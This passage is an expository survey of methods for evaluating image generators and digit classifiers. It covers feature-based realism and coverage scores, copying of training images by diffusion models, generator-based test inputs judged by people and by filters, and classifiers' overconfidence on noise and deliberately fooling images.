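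Precision and coverage also depend heavily on k. Vashist and colleagues compared 10,000 images from iMeanFlow, a one-step generator, with 10,000 real photographs. Raising k from 1 to 3 increased precision from 0.52 to 0.78 and coverage from 0.50 to 0.88.

### Choosing features for digits

All of these scores depend on the network that supplies the features. Inception-v3 was trained to tell apart 1,000 kinds of object in colour photographs, a task that hardly requires it to distinguish a well-formed 4 from a malformed one. Naeem and colleagues tested MNIST digits generated by a GAN. With features from VGG16, another network trained on ImageNet, the density was 0.047, although the digits looked good. With features from a VGG16 with random, untrained weights and 64 outputs, it was 0.491. Random filters still respond to strokes and shapes, and they have not been tuned to photographs. However,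 a higher score does not by itself show that the features are better. Here, the evidence that the score should be higher was that the digits looked good.

Another option is to use a network trained on similar images. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, tested this on brain scans. Given one real and one generated scan, a score based on Inception features picked out the real one 55.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. The same score based on a network trained on radiology images was right 81.9% of the time. But Nishankar and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which ImageNet features agreed better with medical experts than features from other radiology networks did, so training on similar images doesn't always produce better features.

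For MNIST, an evaluator could compute features with a random network or a separate network trained on digits. The network should not be the classifier under test, because its features may be misleading for the digits it misclassifies. Before relying on the features, the evaluator could test them on held-out real digits, which should score well. Distorting these digits should worsen the realism score, and removing all the 8s should worsen the variety score.

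### Distances and one-to-one matching

Better features do not help if the balls are too large. Vashist and colleagues give a small example with five real points at the corners of a pentagon. The six generated points are the pentagon's centre and the corners of a larger, rotated pentagon. No generated point coincides with a real one, yet precision, recall and coverage are all 1 and density is 2.5 when k = 1. The Fréchet distance is 0 because the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

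Their alternative, the Chamfer distance, averages distances directly instead of using balls. Chamfer fidelity is the average distance from a generated image to its nearest real image. Chamfer coverage is the average distance from a real image to its nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. When Vashist and colleagues took real photographs from only 100 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, coverage worsened from 10.1 to 13.0 while fidelity hardly changed, as it should. Coverage also worsened in the test where recall had risen.

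The table gives some of their results for ImageNet generators, each based on 100,000 images. The Chamfer distances use features from DINOv2, a network trained on photographs without labels, and are multiplied by 100.

| Generator | Steps | FID | Chamfer fidelity | Chamfer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 1 | 6.67 | 81.8 | 70.7 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 1 | 2.09 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 250 | 1.92 | 58.0 | 53.9 |
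| iMeanFlow | 1 | 1.48 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Drifting generator | 1 | 1.24 | 69.0 | 57.1 |
| JiT-H/16 (diffusion) | 99 | 1.65 | 56.6 | 52.7 |
| JiT-H trained with a Fréchet-distance loss | 1 | 0.39 | 61.7 | 54.5 |

StyleGAN-XL and DiT-XL/2 have similar FIDs, but DiT-XL/2 is much better on both Chamfer distances. The one-step generators have lower FIDs than DiT-XL/2, but their images are farther from real photographs. In the last two rows, after researchers trained a model to reduce the Fréchet distance itself, its FID fell to less than a quarter of its earlier value and both Chamfer distances got worse, although the cut from 99 steps to one may account for some of that. Precision based on the same DINOv2 features is about the same for BigGAN (0.12) and the drifting generator (0.13), although BigGAN is much worse on both Chamfer distances.

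Much of the disagreement with FID comes from the features. Vashist and colleagues also computed the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, and this distance ranks the seven generators in the same order as Chamfer coverage. The Chamfer distance still has the advantage that an evaluator can trace it to individual images, such as real photographs with no generated image nearby.

*CADMA* (2026) keeps the balls around real images but pairs real images with generated images inside their balls, using each image at most once. Capacity-aware coverage is the largest possible number of pairs divided by the number of real images. Suppose that 100 real 3s lie close together and the generator has produced only ten 3s in that area. Ordinary coverage could be 100%, if every ball contains at least one of the ten, but only ten pairs are possible, so capacity-aware coverage is 10%. The difference between the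 two measures how far the generator under-represents the region. A second score counts the generated images that lie inside a ball but are left unpaired, which indicates that the generator makes too many images of one kind.

*CADMA* tests the measure by splitting real CIFAR-10 photographs into two equal sets and making a single class a growing share of the second, which lowers the ideal coverage from 1 to 0.1. Across this and three similar tests, capacity-aware coverage differed from the ideal by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.035 for the best earlier measure. On StyleGAN-XL's CIFAR-10 images, the method showed that the generator made too many red cars and no old-fashioned aircraft or roosters. The method requires sets of equal size, and its results depend on the features and on k, which *CADMA* sets to 70.

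Nearest-neighbour scores have another weakness in high dimensions. In 10,000 draws from the 784-dimensional Gaussian, each draw is about 36 from its nearest neighbour but only about 28 from the plain grey image at the centre. If a generator returned only that grey image, its outputs would be inside the ball around every real image, so it would score a perfect 1 for precision, coverage and capacity-aware coverage. It would also score better than a perfect generator on both Chamfer distances. The failure would show up in its recall of 0 and its Fréchet distance of 784.

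Image features vary in fewer independent directions, so the effect should be weaker in practice, but Vashist and colleagues' results contain a hint of it. With Inception features, iMeanFlow's images had a Chamfer fidelity of 10.50, slightly better than the 10.59 of real photographs. A generator that scores better than real images may be producing images that are too ordinary, so an evaluator should score a held-out set of real images in the same way and use that score as the target.

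### Testing for copies

The usual test for copying compares each generated image x with the training set. If a₁ is the nearest training image and a₂ the second nearest, x counts as a copy when

‖x − a₁‖ / ‖x − a₂‖ < 1/3

A new digit is usually about equally far from its two nearest training digits, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1, while a copy is much closer to one than to the other. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) use this test in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, measuring straight-line distance between pixel values, and say that the one-third threshold agrees with how people judge similarity.

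The test can miss copies. If the training set contains two nearly identical images, a copy of one is close to both, and the ratio may be near 1. The test can also miss a copy shifted by a few pixels, because shifting changes pixel distances so much. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) instead compares features from a network trained to detect copied images, and counts a generated image as a copy if its cosine similarity to some training image exceeds 0.6. Either test may also flag new images that happen to resemble a training image, such as plain upright 1s. Running the same test on held-out real digits shows how often that happens.

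### Why a perfect denoiser copies its training set

Copying is what the training of a diffusion model would produce if it fully succeeded. For a noisy image y with noise variance t, the best denoiser returns a weighted average of the n training images a₁ to aₙ:

x̂(y, t) = Σᵢ wᵢ aᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − aᵢ‖²/(2t))

As the noise falls, nearly all the weight goes to the nearest training image. If its squared distance from y is 2 less than the next nearest image's, then at t = 0.05 it has e²⁰ (about 500 million) times that image's weight. The sampler therefore ends on a training image, as it always ended on +1 or −1 in the earlier example with two data points. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that this is inevitable unless the number of training images grows exponentially with the dimension.

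Yet diffusion models trained on large collections mostly produce new images. To find out why, Bonnaire and colleagues trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 small grey photographs of faces. During training they repeatedly generated 10,000 faces, measured the FID against separate test faces, and applied the one-third test. With a network of 4 million parameters, the FID was lowest after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs. Copies began to appear after roughly 300 steps per training photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 10 million for 32,768. Between these two points, the network produces good new faces, and this period lengthens as the training set grows.

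Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time at which copying began was proportional to n even when they used the whole training set in every step. Each photograph then appeared equally often regardless of n, so the number of times the network had seen each photograph could not alone explain when copying began.

They argue that the exact score for a finite training set has a smooth part, which reflects the data distribution, and sharp features around each training image at low noise. Neural networks learn smooth functions first. Bonnaire and colleagues solved the training equations for a simplified network and found the same two stages. The smooth part takes a fixed time to learn, while the sharp part takes a time proportional to n. If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, the network cannot represent the sharp part and never begins copying.

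Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in a network with about 500 million parameters, trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. By the end of training, the share of generated images that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped training on the largest set just as copying was about to start, the network produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4.

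In a second experiment, two networks were trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces, and both samplers were started from the same noise. Until the networks began copying their training images, they produced nearly identical faces, which is hard to explain unless both had learned something about faces in general. After that, each network's images became more like those in its own training set.

The number of safe training steps depends on details such as the network's width and the training algorithm. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, wider networks reached good quality sooner but also began copying sooner, and switching to the Adam training algorithm made both happen in far fewer steps. An evaluator who trains a digit generator should therefore save versions of it during training and test each one for copies.

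Jaziri, Mundt and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, found that when a sampling run ends in a copy of a training image, the network's output becomes especially sensitive to changes in one direction at an intermediate noise level. After that point, small changes to the noisy image rarely prevent the copy. They use this sensitivity to detect such runs and steer them away from copying.

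### What remains unexplained

Marion and Wu group the proposed reasons why diffusion models produce new images into three families: limits on what the network can represent, effects of the training algorithm, and tendencies built into the network's design. They consider it largely settled that large models rarely copy because training usually stops long before copying begins. They think the open problem is what a model learns before then. Avoiding copies doesn't ensure good images, since a generator of pure noise also avoids them.

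In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, the FID fell, rose and fell again during training, whether they measured it against training or test images. They had expected it to fall and then rise once copying began. They checked whether the network was learning to remove different amounts of noise at different times, but found no pattern that would explain the second fall. The effect did not appear in similar experiments on ImageNet.

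The FID against the training images also stayed almost equal to the FID against the test images, even as the model began to copy. The two sets come from the same distribution and have nearly the same statistics, so any set of generated images is about equally far from both. Comparing the two scores therefore can't replace a direct search for copies. The open problems Marion and Wu list include finding a measure that reliably distinguishes copies from realistic new images, and explaining how the learning rate, the batch size and the structure of the data affect what a model learns. In their experiments, smaller batches and higher learning rates both improved the best image quality reached before copying began, but existing theory describes the effects of batch size and learning rate only at the end of training.

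## Generating test images that make a classifier fail

A digit classifier with an error rate of 0.1% gets only about one in 1,000 images wrong, so an ordinary test is a slow way to find its weaknesses. Software engineers have therefore written test input generators, programs that search for images a given classifier gets wrong. A newly made image has no label to compare the classifier's answer with, which testers call the oracle problem. Most generators get around this by starting from a seed, an image with a known label, and assuming that small changes leave the label correct.

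### Changing pixels

DeepXplore, an early generator, takes several networks trained on the same images and searches for an image that they label differently. At least one of those labels must be wrong, so the program needs no correct label for comparison. It calculates how each pixel affects the difference between the networks' outputs and changes the pixels in small steps to increase that difference. To keep the images plausible, it can only lighten or darken the whole image, cover part of it with a small patch, or brighten random squares. DLFuzz, a later program, needs only one network. It adds noise that makes a wrong label more likely while keeping the image close to the original.

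Both programs also try to raise neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. The idea comes from software testing, where engineers record how much of a program's code their tests have run. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) found that invalid images can also raise coverage. They used an automatic filter to sort generated images into valid and invalid ones, and in 72% of their comparisons the invalid images achieved at least as much coverage as the valid ones. In one case, adding 100 invalid digits to 100 valid ones raised coverage from 69% to 81%. A test set may therefore have high coverage only because it contains many invalid images.

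Small pixel changes also leave most of the possible digits untested. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that such methods can reach only images close to their seeds, and that the changes often look more like a deliberate attack or a faulty camera than anything a classifier would normally receive. DeepJanus, another generator, converts a digit to a vector drawing and moves the control points of its strokes. This changes the handwriting, but a photograph of a pizza can't be converted to such a simple drawing.

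### Searching a latent space

A generative model offers a more general way to change what an image shows. The search changes the latent vector, and the model turns the result into a new image. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used the same search with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. They score an image x with intended label c by

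F(x) = p(c | x) − max p(k | x), over all classes k other than c

where the probabilities are the classifier's softmax outputs. A 4 that gets 97% for "4" and 2% for "9" scores 0.95. The score approaches 0 as the two probabilities become equal, and it is negative once the classifier prefers another label. The search works as follows:

1. Choose a latent vector and decode it. If the classifier already gives the image the wrong label, discard this seed.
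2. Make 25 copies of the vector and add δε to each, where δ is the step size and ε contains a fresh standard Gaussian draw for every element.
3. Decode all 25 vectors and compute F for each image.
4. If the lowest score is negative, stop and return that image.
5. Otherwise, keep the 10 vectors with the lowest scores and discard the rest.
6. If the lowest score is the same as in the previous round, double δ. If not, reset δ to its starting value.
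7. Refill the population to 25. Each new vector takes its first part from one survivor and the remainder from another, followed by a new random change. Limit every element to the range found in ordinary latent vectors.
8. Return to step 3, and give up after 250 rounds.

With the VAE, the starting vector is the encoding of a real test image. With the GAN, it is a random vector plus the intended label, and with the diffusion model, random noise plus a text prompt that names the class.

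The limits in step 7 help to prevent malformed images, but they still allow latent vectors far from those the generator was trained on. Draws from a 100-dimensional standard Gaussian lie at a distance of about 10 from the origin, whereas a vector with the value 3 in every position could pass the limits and lies at a distance of 30. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) instead adds a term to the search score that favours latent vectors close to the origin. This discourages extreme vectors, but it also favours untypical ones near the origin.

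Other latent searches differ mainly in how they change the latent vector. Sinvad changes one randomly chosen element at a time. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, encode a seed and several images from other classes, then move the seed's vector a set distance towards each of the others. They count any change in the classifier's prediction as a failure, but caution that the change may not be an error. Images on a path from an 8 to a 9 must at some point stop showing an 8, so a changed prediction may be correct.

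Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested whether moving latent vectors towards their average produces better tests. They replaced each vector w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average vector and a smaller ψ gives a more ordinary image. They then blended the result with a vector from a rival class until the classifier's label changed. With no adjustment (ψ = 1), people judged 11 of 25 such MNIST images to be plausible, compared with 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. The images also became more alike, as the average perceptual distance between the plausible ones fell from 0.19 to 0.15. Lowering ψ only as far as each seed required gave 15 plausible images out of 25 with a distance of 0.25, and it used about a third as many seeds. With 25 images per setting, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

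### Drawing images at a chosen confidence

These searches stop at the first wrong label or return whatever they find along a path. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes-TrEx*, draw many images for which the classifier has a chosen confidence, favouring those that the generative model is more likely to produce. To find images that the classifier confidently assigns to one class, they sample latent vectors z with probability proportional to

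p(z) exp(−(1 − f(z))² / (2σ²))

where p(z) is the usual distribution of latent vectors, f(z) is the classifier's confidence in that class for the decoded image, and σ is 0.05. An image with 100% confidence keeps its full weight. At 90% confidence the weight falls to e⁻², or 14%, and at 50% it is practically zero. A smaller σ would match the target more exactly, but it would leave most latent vectors with almost no weight and the sampler with little indication of which way to move.

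This distribution can't be sampled directly, so Bayes-TrEx uses Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its simplest form, the sampler proposes a small random change to the current vector and divides the new vector's weight by the current one's. It accepts the change if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio. After enough steps, the vectors it visits follow the intended distribution. For MNIST, Booth and colleagues used a version that also uses gradients, and drew 2,000 samples for each target.

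Changing the target to about 50% for each of two digits produces images that are ambiguous to the classifier. With a VAE, this method found examples for 38 of the 45 possible pairs of digits. The 10,000 MNIST test images contain only 12 such images, covering 10 pairs. Some of the generated digits are ambiguous only to the classifier. For example, people easily read one as a 7, but the classifier assigns equal probability to 3 and 7.

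The same search failed with a GAN, which produced sharper and more realistic digits. Booth and colleagues attribute the failure to the classifier's confidence about nearly all sharp digits. When they trained another classifier to be unsure about certain digits, the search with a GAN succeeded. This suggests that the VAE's blur caused some of the ambiguity in the first experiment, so the 38 pairs may be weaker evidence about real handwriting than they appear.

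To find confident errors, Booth and colleagues trained a GAN on MNIST with one digit left out, then sampled images that the classifier confidently assigned to the missing digit. If the GAN cannot draw that digit, all of these images are misclassified, and nobody has to label them. The results included thin 8s classified as 1s, and 6s and 9s in particular styles classified as 4s, with average confidence between 95% and 99%. Booth and colleagues note that people might make some of the same mistakes. A thin enough 8 may look like a 1, so this method doesn't entirely remove the need for human checks.

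The ordinary test set gave Booth and colleagues far fewer errors to study. The classifier confidently misclassified only 84 of its digits, and they judged that 60 of these had wrong labels. The count of 60 is probably too high, because the three combined networks in Yadav and Bottou's comparison gave a different label from the official one for only 24 of the 10,000 digits. On Fashion-MNIST, the method found chunky shoes that the classifier labeled as bags, an error it made on none of the test set's ankle boots.

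Booth and colleagues also compared two classifiers trained on photographed house numbers, one of which had also been adapted to MNIST using unlabelled digits. Adaptation raised accuracy on MNIST from 61% to 71%, but the adapted classifier was less reliable when it was confident. To test this, they sampled digits about which each classifier was highly confident and labelled them by hand. The unadapted classifier was right on 80% of these digits and the adapted one on 71%.

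### Filters for invalid images

A generated image exposes an error only if people would give it the intended label. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently assign it one of the task's labels. A valid image doesn't have to be realistic, since people may still recognise a dog in a heavily edited photograph. Its intended label can also be wrong, for example if the search has turned a 5 into a clear 6.

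Having people check whether test images are valid is slow and expensive, so Dola and colleagues built an automatic filter. They trained a VAE on the classifier's own training set, with a decoder that returns a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel. The filter uses these to compute a probability for the original image, which is high when the VAE can reconstruct it accurately. To choose a threshold, they used MNIST test digits as examples of valid images and Fashion-MNIST clothing as examples of invalid ones. With the best threshold, the filter mislabeled fewer than 2% of the images in either set.

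On average, the filter rejected 42% of the tests from three generators. For MNIST, it rejected over 90% of the images to which DeepXplore had added a patch, but under 1% of those with brightened squares. It rejected every image from DeepConcolic, another of the generators. Dola and colleagues then added the VAE's probability to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, to steer the search towards images the filter accepts. This produced more than five times as many valid digits from the same seeds. However, "valid" here means accepted by the filter, so the result doesn't show that people would have accepted the digits.

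Which images the filter rejects also depends on the generative model it uses. The VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's images for three of the MNIST classifiers and under 1% for the fourth. When Dola and colleagues replaced the VAE with PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model, the filter rejected all of the images.

Riccio and Tonella compared this filter with human judgement. They ran five generators on a classifier for each of three datasets and showed the results to 220 online workers, two per image. The workers could name a class or say that the image did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed about validity. The table gives the results for MNIST, where each generator made 100 images from seeds showing a 5:

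| Generator | What it changes | Valid according to people | Valid according to Dola and colleagues' filter | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81% | 35% | 92% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 37% | 99% |
| Sinvad | Latent vector | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| Feature Perturbations | Generator's early layers | 99% | 90% | 54% |
| DeepJanus | Vector drawing | 100% | 97% | 93% |

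People judged 96% of the images valid on average. They disagreed most with the filter about DeepXplore's images. The filter rejected 65 of the 75 that people accepted, and accepted all 18 that people rejected. MNIST digits have a plain black background, so a VAE trained on them reconstructs a faint grey patch badly, while people ignore the patch and read the digit. Some of the images that people rejected were almost completely white or black, and these are presumably easy for a VAE to reconstruct because they contain so little detail.

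The filter was too lenient on ImageNet. It accepted every generated image, as did SelfOracle, a second VAE filter that sets its threshold using only training images. People judged only 60% of Sinvad's images valid and described the others as not showing real objects. Riccio and Tonella explain that a VAE trained on such varied photographs learns to reproduce almost any texture, even when the textures form a meaningless patchwork. The 60% is very uncertain because Sinvad made only 20 ImageNet images and the two workers agreed on only 10 of them. They judged six of those 10 valid, which is compatible with a true share from about 26% to 88%.

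These disagreements arise because the filters measure resemblance to the training images, while people judge what an image shows. Many of the tests that Dola and colleagues counted as invalid were therefore probably readable. Rejecting them makes sense when evaluating how a classifier handles ordinary MNIST digits, but it would defeat the purpose of a test of covariate shift.

Human labels can also improve an automatic filter. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) trains a filter on several measures of how much a generated image differs from its original, and uses active learning to select images for people to label. The filter averaged 97% accuracy, at least 12.9% better than two earlier methods that used the same amount of human effort.

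### When the label changes

Neither VAE filter checks whether a valid image still has its intended label. This was the main problem on MNIST for the two methods that used generative models, because over 40% of their valid images no longer showed a 5. On house numbers, people judged 90% of Sinvad's images valid, but only 9% of those kept the original digit. Nearly all of the classifier's apparent errors on them were therefore correct readings of a different digit.

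Maryam and colleagues studied the same problem with 364 online assessors, again two per image. They generated images from 100 starting seeds for each model and task, and discarded the seeds that the classifier already got wrong. The table shows what remained at each stage when the search started with the larger of two step sizes:

| Task | Generative model | Apparent errors | Valid | Valid with the intended label |
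|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | VAE | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, pizza | VAE | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The diffusion model was the best of the three on photographs but the worst on MNIST, where only 34% of its valid digits kept their label, and only 30% with the smaller step size. The poor MNIST result probably reflects this particular model more than diffusion models in general. Maryam and colleagues trained the VAE and the GAN on MNIST from scratch, but for the diffusion model they briefly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which was made for colour pictures, on each dataset. They also used weaker guidance during the search than when making the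 seeds, which may have let the digits drift from their intended class.

The scoring formula itself rewards label changes. A search can lower F just as much by turning a 4 into a real 9 that the classifier labels correctly as by finding a 4 that it mislabels. An accurate classifier makes few errors, so turning the 4 into a 9 is often easier. Riccio and Tonella had seen a related effect in earlier work, where generators produced more invalid images when they tested a good classifier than when they tested a poor one. Comparing classifiers, or even generators, by counting apparent errors can therefore be misleading.

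### What a found error proves

If people confirm that an image is valid and has the intended label, a wrong answer proves that the classifier fails on at least one such image. It doesn't show how often the classifier fails, because the image came from a search for failures, not a random draw. Suppose one classifier fails on 1 in 1,000 random draws from a generator and another on 1 in 100,000. In 10,000 random draws, the first would make about 10 errors and the second most likely none. But a search from 100 seeds might find an error for 95 of them with either classifier, since it needs only one failure within reach of each seed.

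Byun and colleagues ran both kinds of test on an MNIST classifier. They trained a VAE to draw a digit for a given label, then generated images until they had 1,000 that the classifier labelled differently. One run drew latent vectors at random, and the other searched for vectors that made the classifier uncertain. People then checked the 1,000 images from each run:

| | Random draws | Search |
|---|---|---|
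| Images generated | 300,256 | 3,324 |
| Apparent errors | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Confirmed errors | 663 | 310 |
| Confirmed errors per image generated | 0.22% | 9.3% |

The 9.3% measures how efficient the search was, and a better search would raise it without any change in the classifier. The 0.22% estimates how often the classifier fails on images from this generator. It may be slightly low, because the program skipped errors whose latent vectors were very close to earlier ones. Random drawing was also faster, taking 6 minutes compared with 18, because measuring the classifier's uncertainty took much longer than checking its answer. Search becomes more attractive when errors are rarer or each image takes longer to generate.

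Even the random estimate applies to the generator's images and not to real handwriting. The same classifier had an error rate of 0.85% on real validation digits, almost four times as high. Wrong labels among the real digits may account for part of the gap, but the generator may also have left out the digits that were hardest to read. If it never draws a share m of real digits, the real error rate is

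(1 − m)e + me′

where e is the error rate on the digits it can draw and e′ is the rate on those it can't. With e at 0.22% and m at 5%, an error rate of about 13% on the missing digits would explain the whole gap.

Flaws in the generated images can bias the estimate in either direction. Malformed or mislabelled digits produce false errors, which would have raised Byun and colleagues' figure from 0.22% to 0.33% if nobody had checked them. Flawed images can also hide real errors, which are harder to notice. If the generator produces a 9 instead of the requested 4 and the classifier labels it a 4, the test counts that label as correct. An evaluator should therefore have people check a random sample of the apparent successes as well as the apparent errors.

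A search turns up more of the generator's malformed images than random sampling does, because they are often the easiest way to change the classifier's answer. In Byun and colleagues' experiment, people confirmed 66% of the apparent errors from random draws but only 31% of those from the search. Bayes-TrEx reduces this problem by favouring probable latent vectors, but it samples only images that meet its confidence target, so the number of images it finds is not a failure rate either.

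Booth and colleagues warn that an unsuccessful search does not show that a classifier is safe. The search may have stopped too early, or the generator may be unable to produce the images that would cause an error. If the classifier makes no errors on n random images from the generator, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on its failure rate for that generator's images, provided that the intended labels are correct.

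## What classifiers do with noise and meaningless images

Static and abstract patterns have no correct label, so evaluators look at a digit classifier's confidence on them rather than its accuracy. Ideally, the classifier would give each of the ten digits a probability of about 10%.

### Random noise

In one of the best-known early tests, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*) trained a network with three layers of 256 neurons on MNIST. It misclassified 1.69% of the test digits. Its average softmax confidence was 91% on Gaussian noise, 83% on uniform noise, 92% on the printed letters of notMNIST, and 86% on the test digits it got wrong. Most real digits received still higher confidence, so confidence is somewhat useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but a confidence of 91% doesn't mean a 91% chance of being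 right.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already compared several MNIST classifiers on 10,000 noise images, with every pixel drawn from a standard Gaussian. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave some digit a probability above 50%:

| Classifier | Error rate on noise | Average confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network with a softmax output | 98.35% | 92.8% |
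| Deep network with a separate sigmoid for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Softmax applied to weighted sums of the pixels, with no hidden layers | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| Radial-basis network | 0% | – |

Even with sigmoids, training on digits alone did little to teach the network to make all ten values low for noise. The errors were also very uneven across digits, with the softmax network labelling 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s. We can therefore learn almost nothing from this test about how easily the network labels a meaningless image as an 8.

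The type of noise matters too. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, about two thirds of the values in standard Gaussian noise fall outside that range, so no scanner could produce such an image. Hein and colleagues kept their noise within the range. They made half of the images from uniform random pixels and half by shuffling the pixels of training images, then blurred the results and restored the contrast. On these images, a convolutional network trained on MNIST had an average confidence of 46%, while a larger network trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 82%. Both networks used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that is known to reduce overconfidence. A reported confidence on noise is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the network and the noise.

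### Images made to fool a classifier

Another approach is to search for meaningless images that a classifier is certain about. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) does this with an evolutionary algorithm that stores the best image found so far for each class. In each step, the algorithm picks a stored image, changes it at random and runs the classifier on the result. If the new image gets a higher probability for any class than the image stored for that class, it replaces the stored image.

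They used this algorithm in two ways. The direct method starts with images of uniform noise and changes individual pixels. The indirect method evolves a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, which tends to produce symmetrical or repeating patterns. They also tried a third method, which follows the gradient of a class probability with respect to the pixels.

On MNIST, both evolutionary methods took no more than 200 generations to produce images that a network with a 0.94% error rate classified with a median confidence of 99.99%. The direct images looked like static. The patterned ones had strokes but didn't look like digits, although those classified as 1s tended to contain vertical bars.

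High-confidence images were harder to produce for ImageNet. After 20,000 generations of the direct method, the classifier's median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though its confidence exceeded 99% for 45 of them. With the patterned images, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Following the gradient from an average ImageNet image produced mostly unrecognisable images that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

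The patterned images contained some distinguishing features of the objects they were classified as. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A few such features can be enough for a network to classify an image with high confidence, even without the rest of the object. Other networks often respond to the same features. When Nguyen and colleagues showed patterned MNIST images to a second network that differed only in its random starting parameters, it gave the same label to 46% of them.

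Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such long searches were unnecessary, at least for small images. They took Gaussian noise and made one small change to every pixel in the direction that raised the probability of a chosen CIFAR-10 class. On average, 75.3% of attempts succeeded. The rate was 100% for frogs and trucks but 24.7% for airplanes.

### Retraining on fooling images

One possible defense is to retrain the classifier on the images that fooled it. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 patterned images to MNIST as an eleventh class, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. They repeated this process, adding 1,000 more images each round. By the fifteenth network, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, yet the network still classified new fooling images with a median confidence of 99.15%.

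On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images lowered the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. The retrained network also classified 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of pattern generator as "fooling". It had apparently learned the generator's style, which might not help against images made another way.

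### Newer attacks and newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated these tests on three ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, which Nguyen and colleagues had used, the convolutional network ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16, a transformer from 2020. They also introduced a simpler attack. It starts with a black image, gives one colour channel of a random pixel a random value, keeps the change if the target class becomes more probable, and repeats. The table gives the median confidence across all 1,000 classes:

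| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | 50,000 | 99.2% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
| Evolved pixels | 50,000 | 99.9% | 79.5% | 99.5% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| SPOOF, after retraining | 150,000 | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

The direct method did poorly in 2015 largely because Nguyen and colleagues used only about 8,000 queries per class. SPOOF changed less than 4% of the pixels, so most of each image was still black. The transformer was the easiest to fool, with a median confidence of 95% after 13,700 queries. On MNIST, SPOOF reached 99.68% against a LeNet classifier but had to change 21% of the pixels.

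Retraining had much less effect here than in Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, except on ResNet-50, where the evolved pixels fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. Evolved patterns still reached 84% on the retrained AlexNet, probably because Gupta and colleagues adjusted only its final layer, which left in place whatever the patterns had exploited in the features from earlier layers.

Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, trained a generator to produce such images in one pass. They kept a trained classifier fixed and gave the generator a random vector and a target label. The main loss term penalised the generator when the classifier gave that label less than 100% confidence. Two other terms penalised images whose features were too similar, to stop the generator from repeating one successful image. The generator never had to match real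 images. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, house numbers and CIFAR-10, it produced images for all ten classes that looked unlike the training data but that the classifier labelled with nearly 100% confidence. The paper gives examples but no success rate, so it shows that such images exist and are easy to generate, but not how often the generator succeeds.

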